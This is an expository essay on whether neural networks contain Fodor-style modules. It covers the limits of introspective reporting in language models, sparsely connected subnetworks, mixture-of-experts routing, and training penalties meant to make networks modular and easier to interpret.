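Fodor required the limits on a module to be architectural and lasting, and limits set by a network's wiring meet that requirement. An image encoder also has a specialised job, produces outputs that go beyond what its input guarantees, and relies on its own learned assumptions. It fits Fodor's definition better than the groups of neurons found inside language models, because most of those groups could receive information from almost anywhere in the earlier layers.

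However, any process with two stages and no feedback has this kind of closure, because the first stage cannot use the results of the second. The lower half of a transformer is closed to the upper half for this reason, but the lowest tenth is also closed to the rest. One-way flow therefore gives no reason to treat any particular group of layers as a module.

An image encoder has a clearer boundary, but engineers put it there. This does not seem to matter under the definition of encapsulation, since a system is no less encapsulated because its limits existed before it learned anything. Fodor thought that human input systems were largely innate.

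But Fodor was also making an empirical claim. The human brain has many connections running from higher areas back to lower ones, so beliefs might well have influenced perception, but he claimed that for the most part they do not. The comparable discovery in a network would be a component that could receive relevant information through its connections but had learned weights that kept it out. This limit would be as permanent as the wiring, because the weights stay fixed after training. Neither the two-hop experiments nor the counting tests show that training produces such a component.

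### What a model can report about itself

Fodor's third mark, limited central accessibility, is a limit on what information gets out of a system. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain turns lines and curves into words. The reader has no access to most of this processing, but can describe a plan or an image that comes to mind.

Global workspace theory explains this difference by proposing that the brain has many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and a small shared workspace. Information in the workspace becomes available to many processes, including speech. The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for something similar in language models.

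The researchers began by searching for representations that a model could readily put into words. They calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final layer / change in this layer)

Averaging over prompts distinguishes a direction that raises a word's score across many contexts from one that raises it in only one. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "rabbit" at a rate of 4 in a prompt about magic, 2 in one about pets and 0 in one about tax. The average rate is 2. A direction that raised the score only in one unusual prompt would have an average rate close to zero over a thousand prompts.

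The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. It gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. J-space is their name for the set of activity patterns that combine a small number of these directions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers chose these representations for being easy to put into words, so it is not surprising that a model can report them. More interestingly, the model also uses them for reasoning and can bring them up when instructed to. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

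This looks rather like Fodor's division between input systems and central systems, but it shows only that parsing can go on without the J-space. The J-space might still influence parsing when it is available. To test for encapsulation, researchers could add a concept to the J-space and see whether this changes how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence.

Coherent content appears in the J-space only after about the first third of the layers. Because each layer feeds only later layers within a pass, that content cannot affect what the early layers do in the same pass, though it could still affect any parsing that takes place higher up. The researchers do not claim to have found encapsulated processors, and they write that language models have no obviously separable input processors.

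If much of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, its explanations of its own behaviour may be unreliable. A model could add two numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but then explain that it had carried the one, because people usually explain addition that way.

The wiring does not make such mistakes inevitable. When a model writes an explanation, attention can use activity from the earlier calculation, so some information about the method may be available. The Jacobian lens can also miss things a model is able to report, because its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A model might therefore be able to report a method such as "estimate the total and then correct the last digit" even if the lens did not show it.

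## Networks built or trained to have modules

When researchers find no modules in an ordinary network, the network may have none or the method may be too weak to find them. Networks built with modules help to decide between these explanations, because researchers already know which modules the method should find. They also show whether separate wiring is enough to produce separate functions.

### Two subnetworks and a few connections

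Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two recurrent subnetworks of 100 units each. They connected the units within each subnetwork densely and varied the number of connections between the two subnetworks. Each subnetwork received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second otherwise.

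If the digits are 3 and 8, for example, the answer is 8. The second subnetwork can recognise the 8 by itself and needs only the other digit's parity (odd or even), so one bit in each direction is enough.

The structural modularity of this network depends only on p, the fraction of the possible connections between the subnetworks that exist:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5, its maximum for two equal groups, as the connections disappear.

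Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways. In one, they retrained a small readout to name each digit from the activity of a single subnetwork, then calculated

specialisation = (accuracy on its own digit − accuracy on the other) / (sum of the two)

A subnetwork that is 90% accurate on its own digit and 10% accurate on the other would score 0.8, and one that is 90% accurate on both would score 0.

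By this measure, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections existed in each direction. A measure based on correlations in activity had the same threshold. A third, based on weight masks, rose earlier but stayed low until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the connections exist, the subnetworks showed little or no specialisation on any measure.

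The connections evidently carried much more than the one bit the task required. Training did not penalise the extra information, so a narrow channel between two parts did not keep their contents separate.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, examined what else affects specialisation. Subnetworks specialised more when they had few units as well as few connections. If both received both digits, they divided the work mainly when neither was large enough to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one was then generally enough to identify the other. When there were many connections, specialisation fell sharply as soon as the subnetworks began to communicate, so the timing of the measurement matters, as it did in Swinney's experiment on ambiguous words.

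These measures mostly show what information a subnetwork's activity contains. Even the ablation measure in the later study tests a newly trained readout, not the network's original task. A subnetwork might contain information about the other digit without using it, so the subnetworks could be more separate in function than in the information they contain. But the results are strong evidence that densely connected groups of units need not be specialised, even in a task that seems ideal for dividing the work.

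### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts layer, several small networks called experts take the place of the single network that normally follows attention. A router gives each expert a score for the current token and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. With two active experts, the layer computes

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

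Here x is the token's list of numbers, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their shares. Suppose the router gives two of eight experts scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other six. In one common design, it rescales the top two scores to 0.625 and 0.375, and the other six experts do nothing for that token. The next token may go to a different pair, and each such layer selects experts separately.

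The layer in this example stores four times as many expert weights as it uses for any one token. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes this as the main advantage of the design, since a model can grow without a proportional increase in computation. It also compares the experts to specialised regions of the brain, but the saving in computation does not depend on the experts having recognisable specialities. Training rewards accurate predictions however the experts divide the work, so they might divide it by subject, such as law or chemistry, by type of word, such as numbers or punctuation, or in a way that makes no sense to people.

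Many designs also include a penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, so that all of them are used. This can work against specialisation by subject. If most of the text in a training batch were about law, for example, the penalty would push legal text towards many different experts.

Even if one expert received most of the legal text, this would show only that the router treats legal text differently. Another expert might handle that text equally well. An experimenter would have to ablate the first expert to find out.

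The router resembles the sorting mechanism in Fodor's input problem because it handles every token, while each expert handles only some. It can still be a very small calculation, since earlier layers have already processed the text. As with the proposed cheater detector, producing a representation that is easy to sort may be harder than sorting it.

Experts are also not encapsulated in the way Fodor's modules are. Each has its own weights, which could serve as a private store of knowledge, but its input comes from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of experts in earlier layers. An expert for grammar could therefore use information about the text's topic.

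### Experts for language, logic, people and the world

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues took language models with 1 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, including its attention, to serve as experts. They chose the experts' roles in advance to match brain networks for language, difficult reasoning, thinking about other people, and memory and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a router sent every token to one expert.

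Training had three stages. The researchers first trained each of the four experts on its own set of sentences from 3,055 worked answers to reasoning questions. Another language model had assigned each sentence to one expert. The researchers then froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained the whole model on about 939,000 other examples whose sentences had not been assigned to experts.

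The division largely survived this last stage, even though that stage made up most of the training. Early layers sent most tokens to the language expert. Later layers sent most tokens in mathematics problems to the logic expert and most tokens in a test of empathy to the social expert. For arithmetic word problems, the model used both the logic and world experts.

Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in performance on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. This is half of a double dissociation. The other half is less clear, because performance on social tasks in a broader set of tests fell considerably when the researchers removed the world expert. Removing the language expert usually reduced performance to chance on every test, as would happen if the other experts depended on its early processing. A later version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*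 (2026), reports similar results for mathematics in a model with 3 billion parameters. It also reports that some groups of tasks relied on several experts at once.

To find out whether the labels mattered, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained control models in the same way but assigned the sentences to experts at random. They also trained ordinary models without experts on the same data. The average scores on the reasoning tests were:

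| Starting model | No experts | Random assignment | Assignment by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 |

Separate experts therefore gave no advantage by themselves. Assigning them by subject helped, but improved on an ordinary model by at most one point. This is good evidence that a model can have specialised parts without losing overall performance, but not that experts would divide the work by subject without labels.

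These models also made it possible to check the localisers from *The LLM Language Network*, because each expert's specialty was already known. The language localiser mostly selected units in the language expert, and the localiser for difficult reasoning mostly selected units in the logic expert. The theory of mind localiser failed to pick out the social expert, perhaps because it used only 10 pairs of stories.

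The two successes are encouraging, but the task may have been easier than finding specialised units in an ordinary model. Each token passes through only one expert's small network at each layer. If the router sent most ordinary sentences to the language expert, a localiser could find that expert by detecting where the tokens went. In an ordinary model, every unit processes every token, so a localiser can't rely on routing.

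### Penalties on long connections

Researchers can also start with an ordinary network and train it in a way that encourages it to separate into modules. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives a reason why networks may not become modular otherwise. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's error nor the usual penalties on its weights, so ordinary training does not distinguish nearby units from distant ones. The paper's method gives each unit a position in space and penalizes connections between distant units more heavily.

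Soligo and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards. They added a connection cost to the usual training objective:

cost = λ × sum of log((d − s)|w| + 1)

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the units it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant s adjusts how much distance matters compared with the size of the weight. If s is 0 and λ is 1, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 1.39 at a distance of 3. Two weights of 0.5 at a distance of 1 have a combined penalty of 0.81, so the penalty is lower for one strong connection than for two weak ones.

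During training, the program also swaps the positions of units in the same layer whenever this lowers the penalty. A swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it can shorten long connections. The researchers then remove very weak connections and continue training without the penalty.

Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and guided an agent around a small grid. In one task the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and in another it had to go to the correct one of two keys. The obstacle task also had a three-dimensional version. As the penalty increased, the networks developed a separate module for each axis of movement, such as left-right or up-down.

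Soligo and colleagues tested the modules by setting all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one network, this reduced up and down moves by 95%. They also reversed the sign of every parameter in the same module. Before the reversal, the agent's up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure. Afterward, they led to one success for every 103 failures. The module therefore affected which way the agent moved along that axis, as well as how often.

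In a network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%. The second module therefore had less exclusive control over horizontal movement than the first had over vertical movement.

At the point where modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by an average of 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, but the networks had about 89% to 96% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

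In the key task, both modules kept using the information about which key was correct, however strong the penalty was, because they could not choose a direction without it. In the obstacle tasks, a strong penalty made the modules completely independent, but the networks came to rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles.

This independence comes close to Fodor's encapsulation. An obstacle to the agent's right blocks its next move only if the two are at the same height. A completely separate module for moving left and right cannot use the obstacle's height, even if the module for moving up and down has that information. The network originally had connections that could carry this information, but training removed them. However, the penalty forced this separation, which probably made the network worse at avoiding obstacles. The result is therefore weak evidence that networks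 would develop encapsulated parts because such parts were useful.

### Rewards for clusters

Filan and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that training could make simple layered networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure that does not involve distance. They divided each layer into groups of equal size before training and measured how much of the layer's weight lay within the groups:

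C = sum of squared weights within groups / sum of all squared weights

Training then minimised

total loss = prediction error − λC

If a layer has two weights of 3 within its groups and two weights of 1 between them, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1), or 0.9. With two equal groups, random weights would give about 0.5. When Golechha and colleagues looked for two clusters in an ordinary image classifier, they could raise C only to about 0.6.

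Researchers trained a classifier with four clusters to sort pictures into ten classes, and it was more than 95% accurate on each class. They then switched off either one cluster or all the clusters but one. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another was both necessary and sufficient for recognising lorries. Hod and colleagues had found almost no specialisation by class among the clusters of ordinary classifiers.

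The cluster for ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this is because all three have pointed fronts, but all three also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, which is how Csordás and colleagues explained similar errors. Knowing which classes need a cluster is therefore not enough to determine what the cluster detects.

To measure the gain in interpretability, the researchers removed connections until only those important for recognising a given class remained. The remaining circuits contained an average of 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Clustering made the circuits about a quarter to a half smaller, depending on the class.

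The results for GPT-2 Small are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues trained it further on Wikipedia text while rewarding the formation of clusters, then switched on one of four clusters at a time. Of the predictions that were correct with all four clusters on, about 30% needed more than one cluster in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

Golechha and colleagues take this as a sign that the clustered model needs fewer clusters for each prediction. But they counted the clusters that fail when working alone. If only one of the four fails, each of the other three can produce the right answer by itself. This could mean that the clusters duplicate one another, or that the rest of the model computes most of the answer. Neither would mean that each cluster has its own speciality.

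### Leaks between tidy parts

A penalty can make the wiring look separate while information still passes between the parts. The measure C allows this because it squares the weights. A single weight of 1 between two groups adds 1 to the total, and so do 100 weights of 0.1. But if each sending unit has an activation of 1, the single weight passes a signal of 1, while the 100 small weights can pass a combined signal of 10 to one unit.

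If the squared weights within the groups add up to 99, C is 0.99 in both cases. By this measure, the groups look almost completely separate even when many weak connections between them together carry a strong signal. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues is better here because it increases when a weight is spread over many connections.

Information can also leak between clusters through parts of the network that the penalty does not cover. In GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the weights that bring information into each layer's feedforward network. Attention and the weights that carry the feedforward network's results back to the residual stream could still mix the clusters. A cluster in one layer could therefore use the results of any cluster in an earlier layer.

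In Béna and Goodman's experiment, a small fraction of the possible connections was enough to mix the contents of two subnetworks. Measuring the weights cannot rule out such mixing, so an experimenter would have to test directly whether each cluster is encapsulated.

### Are modular networks easier to understand?

*Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* gives the usual reasons for expecting a network with a router to be easier to understand. The router may divide a problem in an informative way, and each module then has a simpler function to learn. Whether the network is easier to understand depends on how the problem is divided, since even small, perfectly separate modules could have functions that make no sense to anyone.

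Smaller circuits leave less to search, but a circuit with a third fewer weights may be no easier to explain, especially if thousands of weights remain. Golechha and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It solved the task even though all its components became completely clustered. Its internal patterns suggested that it used the method other researchers had already found in an ordinary transformer. The clusters may have made that method easier to trace, but the experiment does not show that they would have made it easier to discover.

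Soligo and colleagues used their penalty on long connections to train a network to play the video game Pong. A picture of the remaining connections showed that the network relied heavily on the opponent's position. This was a useful clue in training, where the opponent always followed the ball, but the network could fail against an opponent that played differently. The researchers removed this input and retrained the network, and its performance fell only slightly.

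Other researchers had already noticed this flaw in networks that play Pong. The network also had only one module, so its few connections, rather than separate parts, made it easier to inspect. To measure the benefit of modularity itself, researchers would have to compare modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections.

Labels can also make a modular network seem better understood than it is. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, removing the world expert harms performance on social tasks, which the experts' names would not lead a reader to expect. Each name describes the examples that an expert first learned from, and later training could have changed what that expert does.

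None of these experiments tested whether people understand modular networks better than ordinary ones. Soligo and colleagues suggest testing this with user studies. Researchers could give people a modular network and an ordinary one that performed equally well, then ask them to predict how each would behave in new situations or after a part was removed.
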